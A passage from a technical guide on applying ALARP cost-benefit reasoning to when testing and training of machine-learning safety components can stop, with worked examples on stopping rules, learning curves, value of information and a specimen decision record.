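Malekzadeh and Bate (2014), in *Making an ALARP Decision of Sufficient Testing*, developed an algorithm for deciding when testing has reached saturation. They knew of no earlier method that quantified an ALARP decision about testing. They studied real-time systems, such as engine controllers, in which a processor runs many tasks and each must finish before a deadline. Testers want to know the longest possible response time, which is the time from a task's release to its completion, but a longer test might always produce a longer response time.

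The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the tests and check the longest response time of each task at regular intervals.
2. Wait until 100 checks in a row have brought no new maximum for a task.
3. Sort the task's response times into 250 bins of equal width, and compare the distribution at one point in the test with the distribution at a point twice as far into it.
4. If the two are nearly identical, the task has converged. Otherwise, keep testing.
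5. End the whole test when the last task converges.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(b) × ln(P(b) / Q(b)), summed over the bins

where P(b) and Q(b) are the shares of response times that fall in bin b in the two distributions. D is zero when they are identical, and the algorithm requires it to be at most 0.000003.

Malekzadeh and Bate ran 20 experiments on simulated sets of tasks and reported two in detail. When the algorithm stopped, the longest response times observed were on average 98.42% and 99.95% of the longest in a much longer simulation. For one task, the first check alone would have ended the test at a maximum of 33,602 time units, 91% of the maximum in the longer simulation. The second check, which compares distributions, kept the test going until the maximum was 36,259, or 98%.

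The algorithm did worse on another task, which often had to wait for others because of its low priority. It stopped testing at a maximum of 44,210, but a test nine times as long reached 48,204. This missed the researchers' benchmark of coming within 5% of the final maximum. They still considered the early stop reasonable because meeting the benchmark would have taken seven times as much testing.

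Whether stopping early was reasonable depends on the task's deadline. If the deadline were 46,000 time units, the task would meet it in the shorter test but could miss it in the longer one. The algorithm doesn't use the deadline or the harm a late task could do. It treats a small rise in the maximum as a small benefit, which is only half of an ALARP calculation.

The longer simulation also falls short of the true worst case. In one set of 20 tasks, the longest response time observed for the lowest-priority task was 41,685 after a couple of hours of simulation and 47,785 after about a week. The worst case calculated by mathematical analysis was 59,621. Malekzadeh and Bate consider the combination of events needed to reach it extremely unlikely in practice, but their percentages compare the algorithm's results with the longest observed time rather than the calculated worst case.

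The algorithm's settings were originally chosen by trial and error. Malekzadeh, Bate and Punnekkat acknowledged this problem in *Using Design of Experiments to Optimise a Decision of Sufficient Testing* and used planned experiments instead. Malekzadeh and Bate add in *Influential Nuisance Factors on a Decision of Sufficient Testing* that the early successes were on sets of tasks with similar characteristics. A team therefore can't copy the 100 checks or the 0.000003 to another kind of system.

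The approach could work for a fixed version of a learned component in simulation. The team would record the smallest gap between the vehicle and a worker in each run, and stop once the smallest gap so far and the distribution of gaps had both been stable for a long time. It would have to start again after retraining, because the new version may behave differently. The team could evaluate its stopping rule as Malekzadeh and Bate did, by running one test much longer than usual and checking what an earlier stop would have missed.

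### Predicting the gain from more training data

Past rounds show what the team has already gained, but an ALARP decision needs an estimate of what the next round would gain. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes how to extend the learning curve beyond the present data. If each additional sample and each error has a fixed cost, the extended curve shows when labelling more data is no longer worth it. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) proposed deciding when to stop by comparing the expected gain from more labels with their cost.

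Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, write the total cost as

C = (1 − a) × m × N + j × l

where a is the model's accuracy, m is the cost of a wrong prediction, N is the number of predictions over the model's lifetime, j is the number of labels and l is the price of each. For an ALARP decision, (1 − a) should be the rate of safety-related failures and m the harm each one causes on average. The formula weighs costs and benefits equally, so the team also has to apply the disproportion factor.

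Suppose a team measures failure rates of 1.00%, 0.77% and 0.60% with 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 training images. Two curves fit these results equally well. One, 0.002 + 0.8/√n, where n is the number of images, levels off at 0.2%. The other, 0.01 × (n/10,000)^−0.368, keeps falling towards zero.

| Training images | Curve that levels off | Curve that keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
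| 20,000 | 0.77% | 0.77% |
| 40,000 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 160,000 | 0.40% | 0.36% |
| 640,000 | 0.30% | 0.22% |

To reach 0.3%, the team would need 640,000 images according to the first curve but only about 260,000 according to the second. According to the first curve, no amount of data would be enough to reach 0.2%.

The curves' predictions differ much less for the next round. Suppose the component will make five million predictions, each failure causes £1 of harm on average and each label costs £1. Going from 40,000 to 80,000 images would cost £40,000 and prevent about £5,900 or £6,800 of harm, depending on the curve. The cost is 5.9 to 6.8 times the benefit, so with a disproportion factor of 3 the team can skip the round under either curve. An extrapolation can therefore be good enough for an ALARP decision even if it is useless for predicting when the component will meet its target.

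Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, found the same sensitivity in real data. Their image classifier needed 900,000 photographs to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four kinds of curve to results from up to 600,000 photographs and predicted the accuracy at 900,000 with errors of 1 to 6 percentage points. But when they used those curves to estimate the number of photographs needed, they were off by 120,000 to 310,000. The predictions were far worse with much less data. The error of the standard power-law curve was nearly five times as large when it was fitted to a tenth of the data as when it was fitted to half.

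Each kind of curve almost always erred in the same direction, either too optimistic or too pessimistic, so a team can fit several kinds and treat the results as rough limits. Lucas and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each round and adding a correction learned from earlier projects. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) uses a piecewise power law, which in most cases estimated data needs more accurately than a single power law. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of extrapolation also varies in medicine and cites better results when researchers added similar data from elsewhere.

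Teams that use active learning, in which the model chooses the images that people label next, often want a stopping rule that needs no extra labels. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared 13 such rules on nine datasets with three types of model, and no rule was best for every application. One rule stops labelling when successive versions of the model agree almost perfectly on the same images. For a safety component, this agreement is weak evidence because every version may make the same dangerous mistake.

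### Estimating failure types that nobody has seen

A team that is testing a fixed version may want to know whether more tests would reveal new kinds of failure. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a survey of species, in which a biologist who keeps finding animals seen only once can expect to find more new ones. It uses the Good–Turing estimator:

chance that the next test shows a new type = (types seen exactly once) / (number of tests)

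Suppose 20,000 simulated runs have shown 12 types of failure exactly once, each in a different run. If the team set aside one run at random, the chance that it contained a type missing from all the others would be 12/20,000, or 0.0006. The next run has almost the same chance of revealing a new type, so the team can expect one new type per 1,667 runs, which costs £5,000 at £3 a run. The count of 12 could easily have been 6 or 21 by chance, so the true cost per new type may be anywhere from about £3,000 to £10,000.

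To decide whether to continue, the team adds the cost of correcting a new type and compares the total with the harm that correction would prevent. If the runs represent actual use, 0.0006 is also an estimate of how often unseen types will cause failures in use. If the target is one failure in 1,000 encounters, unseen types would account for 60% of the failures allowed.

The estimate depends on how the team defines a type of failure. If the team treats every failure as unique, each one is a type seen once, and the estimate equals the ordinary failure rate. If it puts all failures into one type, the estimate soon falls to zero. A useful definition groups failures that the same correction would probably fix, and the team has to write that definition down before counting.

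The estimate is too high when several new types appear together. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program whose hundredth run enters a new area and reaches about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The formula then gives 1,021/100 = 10.21, which can't be a probability. Their correction counts the runs that contain at least one item seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the corrected estimate is 0.03. If the 12 failure types above had appeared in only eight runs, the corrected estimate would be 8/20,000 = 0.0004, and finding a run with something new would cost £7,500.

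Lee and Böhme tested the correction on eight programs using fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The correction's median error was a fifth of the older formula's. A tester who used the older formula to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time as one who used the correction.

Both versions require the tests to be independent samples from an unchanging source. Many fuzzers use earlier results to choose the next inputs, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the test. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, warn that an engineer who trusts the estimate in this situation may stop even though reaching the acceptable risk would take orders of magnitude more testing. Searching for cases similar to earlier failures creates the same problem. The team should base the estimate on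 a random sample and keep its targeted search separate.

Discoveries usually become rarer as testing continues. In an example in *STADS*, finding a new path through a program takes 1.5 minutes after 12 hours of testing, but 15 minutes after 24 hours. Lee, Tantithamthavorn and Böhme suggest that a team could stop when the rate falls below a preset figure, such as 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. Waiting for discoveries to end would not work for a road vehicle, because there is always another type of traffic scenario to find, as Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*

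### Software release models

Conventional software also has cost-based stopping rules. S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows published one in their 1988 paper *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, and a 2016 blog post with the same title works through it. In the simple version, a day of testing costs f, fixing a bug after release costs c more than fixing it before, and testers find each remaining bug at the same rate, μ, per day. If R bugs remain, a day of testing finds about μR of them and saves about cμR. The team should stop when this saving falls to f, which happens when about f/(cμ) bugs remain.

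The team doesn't know R, but it does know k, the number of bugs it has found by day t. The rule is to stop as soon as

(f / c) × (e^(μt) − 1) / μ ≥ k

In the blog post's simulated example, the software has 1,250 bugs, μ is about 0.019, and finding a bug before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day of testing. The rule ends testing on day 82, with 989 bugs found and about 261 left. If finding a bug early saved the cost of a whole day, testing would continue for about 160 days and leave about 50 bugs.

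A safety team would count the harm from each bug as part of c. If c consisted entirely of that harm, a disproportion factor of 3 would triple c and reduce the number of bugs left at the end to about 87.

These models assume that the software starts with some number of bugs and that fixing one leaves the others as they were. The blog post notes that fixing a bug often creates new ones, and that assuming independent discovery times is convenient but not very realistic. Retraining breaks the assumptions more completely. It can remove ten weaknesses at once, create five more and change how often the remaining ones cause a failure. The bugs found so far then come from several versions of the component, and neither k nor μ has a clear meaning for the latest one. A team can still use such a rule for the conventional code around the component. For the component itself, it can still compare the cost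 of another day's testing with the harm that day would prevent, if it estimates both afresh for each version.

### When a plateau misleads

A flat curve may mean only that one method has reached its limit. Malekzadeh and Bate explicitly leave aside whether another way of testing would find new problems. Every learning curve has the same limitation, because it assumes one model and one way of collecting data. In the warehouse example, correcting labels made further improvement possible after more images had stopped helping. A team can check for this by listing other kinds of measure at the start and giving the promising ones a small trial before stopping. The list should include changes to the training method, since Bernhardt and colleagues found that learning from unlabelled images could help more than perfect labels.

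Overusing the analysis data can also cause a plateau. Repeatedly choosing the version that scores best on the same encounters can leave few errors to remove there, even if the model still makes many avoidable errors on new data. To check for this, the team sets aside a second analysis set at the start and opens it only when the curve looks flat. Suppose the latest version makes 20 errors on the old set of 20,000 encounters and 50 on a fresh set of the same size. The standard error of the difference is about 8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The team should then use the fresh set for further analysis and leave the final test data unopened.

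A component can get much better at handling rare, dangerous cases while its average error rate barely changes. Suppose a component that detects people misses 1% of them overall. Workers crouching on the floor make up one encounter in 1,000, and the component misses 40% of them. Better training data reduce this to 5%, but the overall rate falls only to 0.965%, which looks like saturation. If missing a crouching worker does 20 times as much harm as any other miss, the same change reduces total harm by 40%. The team therefore needs a separate curve for each dangerous condition, with enough analysis data to measure it, and should weight failures by the harm they could cause.

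This check works only for conditions that somebody has listed. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that hazardous situations may have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the risk comes from many situations that are each very rare. Finding enough of them may then cost more than any developer can afford. Suppose 10,000 situations each occur once in ten million encounters and always cause a failure. Together they cause one failure in 1,000 encounters, but finding and correcting 100 of them lowers that rate by only 1%.

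The team can detect such a tail by counting failure types. In 20,000 random runs, the component would fail about 20 times, and almost every failure would be of a type seen only once. Further work on individual cases would bring little improvement, yet the remaining risk would be substantial. A lower speed limit or a second sensor might protect against many of these situations at once, so the team should try such measures before claiming saturation.

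Teams sometimes run out of money and report saturation. The data-collection procedure that Lucas and colleagues describe ends either when the model reaches its target score or when the permitted number of rounds is over. Anyone who sees only the final dataset can't tell which happened. Comparing the last rounds with the minimum ratio is a way to check a claim of saturation. Had the warehouse team stopped after round 2, its records would show that it had just paid £4,000 for each unit of improvement, well within its £9,000 limit. Although its budget would have run out, under ALARP the team would still have to carry out the next round unless it had other evidence that the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

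## What another round of test evidence is worth

Testing a finished component does not make it safer, so a test is worth paying for only if its result could change the company's decision, for example from releasing the component to rejecting it. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with the new evidence instead of deciding now. Raiffa and Howard proposed this way of valuing evidence in the 1960s, according to *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024). The method assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, for whom a 1% chance of losing £1 million is as bad as a certain loss of £10,000.

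### The calculation

Suppose a company has built a component that lets its factory robots read hand signals. Without it, the robots have to wait until people walk away, which would cost £100,000 in lost time over the life of the fleet. The team is 80% sure the component is good. Over the same period, a good component would do £20,000 of harm and a poor one would do £600,000.

If the company has to decide now, releasing the component costs 0.8 × £20,000 + 0.2 × £600,000 = £136,000 on average, so keeping the robots waiting is cheaper at £100,000. If the company knew for certain whether the component was good or poor, it would release a good one and reject a poor one, at an average cost of 0.8 × £20,000 + 0.2 × £100,000 = £36,000. Perfect information is therefore worth £100,000 − £36,000 = £64,000.

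A real test makes mistakes. If 90% of good components pass and 5% of poor ones do, the company will release the component after a pass and keep the robots waiting after a fail. This costs £47,400 on average, so the test is worth £52,600. In general,

V = minₐ E[C(a)] − E_z[minₐ E[C(a) | z]]

where a is an option, C(a) is its cost and z is the test result. The first term is the best expected cost now. The second is the expected cost when the company sees the result before it chooses.

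The value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of a test, because a company that knows the truth can always do at least as well as one with only a test result. It is also easier to calculate, since nobody has to model the test. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) uses it as a stopping rule for people who search large collections of documents: they should stop if perfect information would be worth less than the cost of reading the next document.

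### Three ways to inspect a weld

Di Francesco and colleagues apply this method to a learned component in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025). Three of the five researchers list HSE as an affiliation. The component is a neural network that uses radiographs (X-ray images) to classify steel welds as sound, cracked, porous or lacking penetration (weld metal is missing from the joint).

The comparison covers three inspection methods. Under manual inspection, a person examines every radiograph and never makes a mistake. Under automated inspection, the company repairs whatever defect the network reports, and pays for two repairs if the repairers find a different defect. Under the hybrid method, an inspector checks only the welds that the network classifies as cracked or lacking penetration.

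| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Manual evaluation of one radiograph | £350 |
| Repairing cracking | £1,000 |
| Repairing porosity | £500 |
| Repairing lack of penetration | £3,000 |
| Failure after missed lack of penetration | The full failure cost |
| Failure after missed cracking | Half the failure cost |
| Failure after missed porosity | A tenth of the failure cost |

The cost of a failure is uncertain. About three-quarters of failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average. The mean cost per failure is therefore £97,500.

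The researchers tested the network on 246 radiographs:

| True condition | Images | Classified correctly | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 77 | 72 | 4 classified as porosity, 1 as cracking |
| Cracking | 64 | 62 | 2 classified as sound |
| Porosity | 45 | 37 | 7 classified as sound, 1 as lack of penetration |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 60 | None |

From these results and prices, they calculated the expected cost per radiograph:

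| True condition | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Recalculating from the published inputs reproduces every row except porosity, for which it gives about £2,153 for automated inspection and £2,032 for the hybrid method. Manual inspection is the cheapest method for porous welds under both the published and recalculated figures.

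### Sixty images without an error

In the last row of the table, automated inspection costs over £1,100 more per weld than paying an inspector, even though the network classified all 60 images of lack of penetration correctly.

The reason is the prior, the assumption about the network's reliability before the test. Di Francesco and colleagues start by counting one imaginary image for each of the four possible classifications. After 60 correct answers, the counts are 61 correct and one for each kind of error, out of 64. The network therefore has a 1-in-64 chance of calling a defective weld sound, and the expected cost is

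(61 × £3,000 + £97,500 + £4,000 + £3,500) / 64 = £4,500

The £97,500 is for a missed defect, and the £4,000 and £3,500 are for welds that need two repairs. The missed defect contributes £1,523 to the average, although nobody has seen the network miss one. Including it is reasonable because 60 correct answers are compatible with a miss rate of almost 5% at 95% confidence.

After n images without an error, the expected cost is

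3,000 + 96,000 / (n + 4)

Automated inspection becomes cheaper than the inspector's £3,350 after 271 error-free images, 211 more than the researchers had. The 271 figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows by changing one input in each row.

| Change | Error-free images needed |
|---|---|
| None | 271 |
| The prior counts half an image per classification | 136 |
| Inspectors miss 1 defect in 100 | 71 |
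| Only one missed defect in ten leads to a failure | 20 |
| Each failure also has a 5% chance of killing someone | 594 |

The researchers compared the network with inspectors who miss nothing, which they call unrealistic, because that was the hardest benchmark. If inspectors missed more than about 1.2% of these defects, automated inspection would already be cheaper with the existing 60 images. The calculation also counts the full cost of a failure for every missed defect, though some defective welds would probably hold.

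The fifth row uses the official value of £2,264,000 per death. The study puts a single price on each failure and doesn't separate injuries from repairs and lost production. A company that uses the method for an ALARP argument has to separate them, because the disproportion factor applies to harm to people, not to the company's own savings.

### What more weld images would be worth

Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that further verification is worth at most £5,107 for 100 radiographs of welds that lack penetration. They calculate that it is worth nothing for sound welds, because they expect the hybrid method to remain the cheapest whatever they learn about the network.

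The £5,107 figure appears too high. The published inputs give it only if verification also reveals how much a failure would cost, which no test of the network could do. Perfect knowledge of the network's reliability alone is worth about £3,300. The network has about a one-in-five chance of being reliable enough to replace the inspector, in which case the company would save about £170 per weld on average.

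A real test is worth less. With fewer than 211 additional images, no result could make automated inspection cheaper, so the test has no value. With exactly 211, automated inspection would be cheaper only if the network classified every image correctly. Under the study's prior, this has a 1.2% chance of happening and would save £0.91 per weld, so the test is worth about a penny per weld. A test of 1,000 images is worth about £25.50 per weld, because the network could then miss up to two defects and still replace the inspector.

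A company should therefore not judge a test by the value of the next image alone. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) notes that its own rule for choosing software repairs evaluates only one test ahead, so it can reject several tests that would be useful together. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) avoids this problem by considering the whole remaining budget of labels. Its method stops if no rival could overtake the current best candidate, even if every remaining label favoured that rival.

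The value of a test also grows with the number of decisions it informs. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give the net benefit of a study as

M × V(N) − W × N

where M is the number of times people will make the decision, V(N) is the value per decision of a sample of N, and W is the cost of each additional case. If an inspector labels the 1,000 weld images at £350 each, they cost £350,000. At £25.50 per weld, the company would need to inspect about 13,700 welds that lack penetration to recover this cost.

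The company doesn't know which welds lack penetration before inspecting them, so it has to choose one method for a mixture of welds. Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that the hybrid method is the cheapest if more than about 84.5% of welds are sound and the rest are divided equally among the three defects. In a project with 90% sound welds, learning exactly how often the network misses lack of penetration would have only about a 3% chance of changing this choice.

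### Why this is not the ALARP test

Di Francesco and colleagues say that model risk has reached ALARP when the cost of further verification would exceed its benefits. This is an ordinary cost-benefit rule. British law requires the cost to be grossly disproportionate to the benefits, not just greater.

The difference can change the choice of inspection method. Suppose a project has 1,000 welds, of which 900 are sound and the other 100 are divided equally among the three defects. Recalculating the costs from the network's test results gives:

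| Cost for 1,000 welds | Manual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and repairs | £500,000 | £207,000 |
| Expected failures | £0 | £176,000 |
| Total | £500,000 | £383,000 |

The hybrid method has the lower total cost, but it misses about seven defects. Manual inspection would cost £293,000 more and prevent £176,000 of failures, so the extra cost is 1.7 times the benefit. If the failure cost were entirely harm to people, a company with a disproportion factor of 3 would have to inspect every weld manually. It could use the hybrid method only if more than about 94% of welds were sound.

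However, multiplying the £5,107 by 3 would not turn it into an ALARP limit. The manual inspectors in the study already find every defect, so further evidence about the network could not make the welds safer. It could only let the company stop paying inspectors, and safety law does not require a company to buy evidence to save money. Giving safety more weight by tripling the failure cost even reduces the value of perfect knowledge of the network's reliability, from about £3,300 to £1,100 per 100 welds, because the network is then less likely to be good enough to replace the inspectors.

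Gross disproportion can also make a test compulsory when the ordinary calculation gives it no value. Suppose that keeping the factory robots waiting would cost £500,000 instead of £100,000. The company would release the component without a test, since the expected harm is £136,000. If the component failed a test, the expected harm would rise to about £428,000, which is still less than the cost of waiting. The company would release the component whatever the result, so the test has no value in the ordinary calculation.

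With a disproportion factor of 3, the test matters because the company has to keep the robots waiting after a failure, when waiting costs only 1.2 times the harm it would prevent. Testing first and waiting after a failure would reduce the expected harm from £136,000 to £20,400, which justifies spending up to £346,800. Waiting after a failed test costs £135,000 on average (27% of £500,000). That leaves £211,800 for the test, so the company has to run it unless it costs more than that.

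A team should therefore apply the disproportion factor to each decision that could follow from the test, not to the final value of information. A fixed safety target adds another constraint. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that if nobody would use a model without a validation study, analysts should measure the study's value against the default option. If the company may not release the component until it passes, the default is to keep the robots waiting, which costs £500,000. The same test is then worth £344,600 on the ordinary calculation.

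### Other ways to price test evidence

Medical researchers have taken a similar approach to prediction models. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) is, by its own account, the first work to define the value of a validation study of a given size for such models. Sadatsafavi and colleagues then applied the idea to a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate.

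The researchers imagined that London hospitals had to choose between treating everyone, treating no one, and treating only the patients the model classified as high risk. A conventional calculation for estimating the model's performance precisely required 1,056 patients. A stricter version, with a 90% chance of reaching the desired precision, required 1,181. A 90% chance of identifying the best of the three strategies required only 306. Increasing the sample from 522 to 1,181 would improve the expected benefit to patients by only 8.8%, and the researchers recommended 522.

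The study's measure of benefit weighs the patients doctors treat correctly against those they treat unnecessarily. At the study's threshold, missing one patient who deteriorates counts as much as treating four who do not need treatment. If missing a patient were much worse, the best strategy and the value of the study could both change. A safety team using this method has to justify the same kind of trade-off.

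*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on evaluations of language models, instead stops testing where estimates are precise enough and moves the effort to where uncertainty remains. This is useful when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars, but it can direct effort to tests that won't affect any decision. In the weld study, the network missed 7 of 45 porous welds, so its miss rate for them is high and uncertain. Automated inspection of these welds would be cheaper than manual inspection only if the rate were below about 4%. More images of porous welds are therefore unlikely to change the choice of method, even if they narrow the estimate.

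*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a dollar value to each error that testers find. If labelling an image costs $1 and finding an error is worth $20, its rule stops testing when fewer than 5% of new labels reveal an error. The method starts with the images the classifier is least certain about and estimates the current error rate from the last 20 labels.

On 10,000 small photographs, the rule stopped after 23.5% of the labels, having found 945 of 1,196 errors (79%). Its net value was 16,552, compared with 13,920 for labelling everything. But when labelling continued until 50 labels in a row revealed no errors, it found 90% of the errors and raised the net value to 18,272, so the rule had stopped too early even by its own measure.

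Labelling would also have stopped at the same point if each error had been worth $100. Shen and colleagues found that every threshold from 1% to 5% gave the same result, which they attribute to sharp drops in the error rate. A simpler explanation is that, with a window of 20 labels, the lowest possible estimate above zero is 5%, so all of these thresholds require 20 labels without an error. A safety team that puts a high value on each error would need a much larger window for that value to affect when it stops.

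The rule also gives each error the same value whether or not anyone acts on it. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show mathematically that evaluation has no gross value if the repair schedule is fixed in advance or the company has no capacity for repairs. More capacity does not always make findings more valuable. Knowing which of two faults is worse is valuable to a company that can repair only one, but a company that can repair everything at no cost will do so whatever the evaluation finds. These results come from a model. The paper also studies 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent, but does not use them to estimate the evaluation's value.

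The budget for testing a learned component should include the means to act on the result. If a company has promised to deliver its robots on 1 March and will not delay for any reason, a test in February cannot prevent harm unless the company can still restrict how customers use the robots.

### Buying evidence and reducing risk

A test can have no value even when the risk is substantial. In the example where waiting costs £500,000, the component would do £136,000 of expected harm. The ordinary calculation still gives the test no value, because the company has only two options and one is cheaper whatever the result.

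Adding an option can change what a test is worth. Suppose the company could fit laser scanners for £150,000 and prevent nine-tenths of the harm. On the ordinary calculation, it would still release the component without scanners if it had to decide now, but it would fit them if the component failed the test. Testing first would cut the expected cost from £136,000 to about £72,500, so the same test would now be worth about £63,500. The team should therefore list the available safeguards before it calculates a test's value.

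A good result from a test costing £30,000 would lower the team's estimate of the risk, but the test wouldn't make the robots any safer. The scanners prevent nine-tenths of the harm whether the component is good or poor, so they reduce the expected harm from £136,000 to £13,600. If the robots are already in service and the test takes six months, people remain exposed to the full risk during that time unless the company fits the scanners or restricts the robots.

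Scanners can also make the final test cheaper, because a less strict target for the component takes fewer test cases to demonstrate.

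## Recording the decision to stop and reopening it

A company that stops work on a learned component may have to defend that decision years later to an inspector, a court or its own engineers. British law does not require a separate document showing that a risk is ALARP, but ONR expects written evidence and notes that a company in court would have to produce some. The company bears the burden of proof, so even a good decision is hard to defend without a record. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), written mainly for offshore platforms, asks companies to justify in writing the options they adopted and those they rejected. ONR adds that the options listed should include partial measures and combinations of measures.

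### A specimen record

The record should let a reviewer who was not involved in the decision repeat the reasoning. This example record for the stop-sign recogniser uses invented figures. Each car in a fleet of 1,000 passes ten stop signs a day for three years, which comes to about 11 million signs across the fleet.

| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Component | Version 14, for public streets in Germany; replacement due in three years |
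| Stopping rule | End a kind of work after two rounds in a row that each cost more than ten times the harm they prevent |
| Date of the rule | 3 March, before the first round |
| Target | At most 0.2% of stop signs missed, at 99.99% confidence |
| Test result | 50 misses in 100,000 independent images on 20 May; about 55 allowed; no earlier final tests |
| Remaining data faults | At most 0.1% of test labels wrong; an audit of 9,899 labels found no fault |
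| Assumptions | At most 0.01% of signs lie outside the operating scope; the test images represent the streets; a missed sign does £20 of harm on average |
| Dissent | One engineer believes too few test images show signs with stickers; unresolved |
| Acceptance of the risk | Head of vehicle safety, 2 June, on the test team's advice |

Label faults and signs outside the scope use up 0.11 percentage points of the target. The test therefore has to rule out a miss rate of 0.09%, which allows about 55 misses.

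The record should also list the measures the team considered. At a miss rate of 0.05%, the recogniser would miss about 5,500 signs in three years, causing £110,000 of harm.

| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented | Cost ÷ benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 more training images | £400,000 | £5,500 | 73 | Rejected |
| Three networks that vote on each sign | £1,000,000 | £22,000 | 45 | Rejected |
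| Checking against a map of known signs | £150,000 | £55,000 | 2.7 | Adopted |

The company uses a disproportion factor of 10. The test and audit results are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 0.18%, which would lower the ratios for the rejected measures to about 20 and 12. Both are still above 10, so the rejections would stand, but a reviewer could challenge the assumption that a missed sign does £20 of harm. If the harm were £25, the lower ratio would fall just below 10.

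Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl. The templates list the evidence needed to support an ALARP claim about a learned component. This evidence includes a brainstormed list of possible design controls, the use of good practice in machine learning, a review of the controls by people with experience of machine learning and autonomy, and an analysis of each control's benefits and drawbacks. Their examples of controls include combining several networks, having the component monitor itself, checking the machine-learning libraries for faults and testing more. Besides expense, they consider drawbacks such as the possibility that several networks together may respond too slowly. The specimen is incomplete by this standard because it does not show who drew up the list of measures or what good practice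 they followed.

The templates also let the team record dissent. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. Some defeaters suggest that the claim is false, while others only weaken the support for it. The engineer's point about stickers only weakens the support, because it does not show that the recogniser misses signs with stickers. The team could test more of these signs, narrow its claim, or show that they are too rare to matter. Each answer can raise new doubts, for instance about the people who reviewed it, so the team has to keep the detail in proportion.

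### Common misreadings of ALARP

In *Interpreting ALARP* (2013), Menon, Bloomfield and Clement examined safety cases from several industries and found that companies commonly show they have reduced the risk from each hazard to ALARP, then conclude that the risk of the whole system is ALARP. This does not follow, partly because one measure can reduce several risks. Suppose a labelling tool costs £300,000 and would prevent £20,000 of harm in each of five components. Its cost is 15 times the benefit for any one component, so if five teams each assessed it for their own component and rejected measures costing more than 10 times their benefit, all five would refuse it. For the five components together, the cost is three times the benefit, so the company has to buy the tool.

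Reducing one risk can increase another. A team responsible only for missed stop signs would not count the collisions that happen when a more sensitive recogniser brakes for signs that do not exist. Menon and colleagues give a military example in which more realistic training makes training more dangerous but operations safer. The training risk is then no longer ALARP by itself, although the combined risk of training and operations may be.

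They also write ALARP as a comparison between designs. With the signs rearranged, a design with risk R and cost C is not ALARP if another design has a lower risk, R′, and either costs less or satisfies

(R − R′) / (C′ − C) > k

where C′ is the other design's cost and k is the risk reduction per extra pound above which the company must pay. The comparison covers only designs that somebody has thought of, so the company must also justify how it searched for them.

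Another mistake is to treat greater confidence as lower risk, because testing changes only the estimate of the risk. Menon and colleagues found no consensus on whether an ALARP argument should use the expected risk or the worst case, which is a reason to record both, as the specimen does for the miss rate.

### What a reviewer should check

A team should store its stopping rule, with the date, in a version-control system before work starts. Suppose four rounds of work cost 4, 12, 6 and 14 times the harm they prevented, and the disproportion factor is 10. A rule that ends work after one round above 10 would have stopped the team after round 2, but a rule that requires two such rounds in a row would not have stopped it even after round 4. A team that chose its rule after seeing these results could justify either decision. If a team later changes its rule, it should record the reason and the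 results it had seen by then.

The reviewer should then check whether the team considered different kinds of measures, because a plateau may mean only that one method has reached its limit. Oil & Gas UK ranks eliminating a hazard first, followed by preventing, detecting and controlling it, and then limiting the consequences and helping people escape. For the recogniser, the company could avoid routes with stop signs, improve the model, compare its output with a map, or lower the car's speed near junctions. More data and longer training both aim to improve the model, so a record that lists only those two covers one level of the ranking.

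It also matters who made the judgement. The company always has both the legal duty and the bill for safety measures, so it cannot completely separate the two roles. But it can have someone besides the manager whose budget would fund the next round judge whether that round is worthwhile. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors that has since been withdrawn, required them to judge gross disproportion as a team. A company could do the same, with at least one team member from outside the project.

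### Reverse ALARP

A company may try to use the cost-benefit calculation to justify giving up an existing safeguard. For example, suppose the radar that backs up the recogniser fails in a two-year-old car, and the company calculates that replacing it would cost far more than the harm it would prevent before the car is scrapped. Oil & Gas UK calls this reverse ALARP and rejects it. It reasons that because the company once installed the safeguard, restoring it must be good practice, which a cost argument cannot override.

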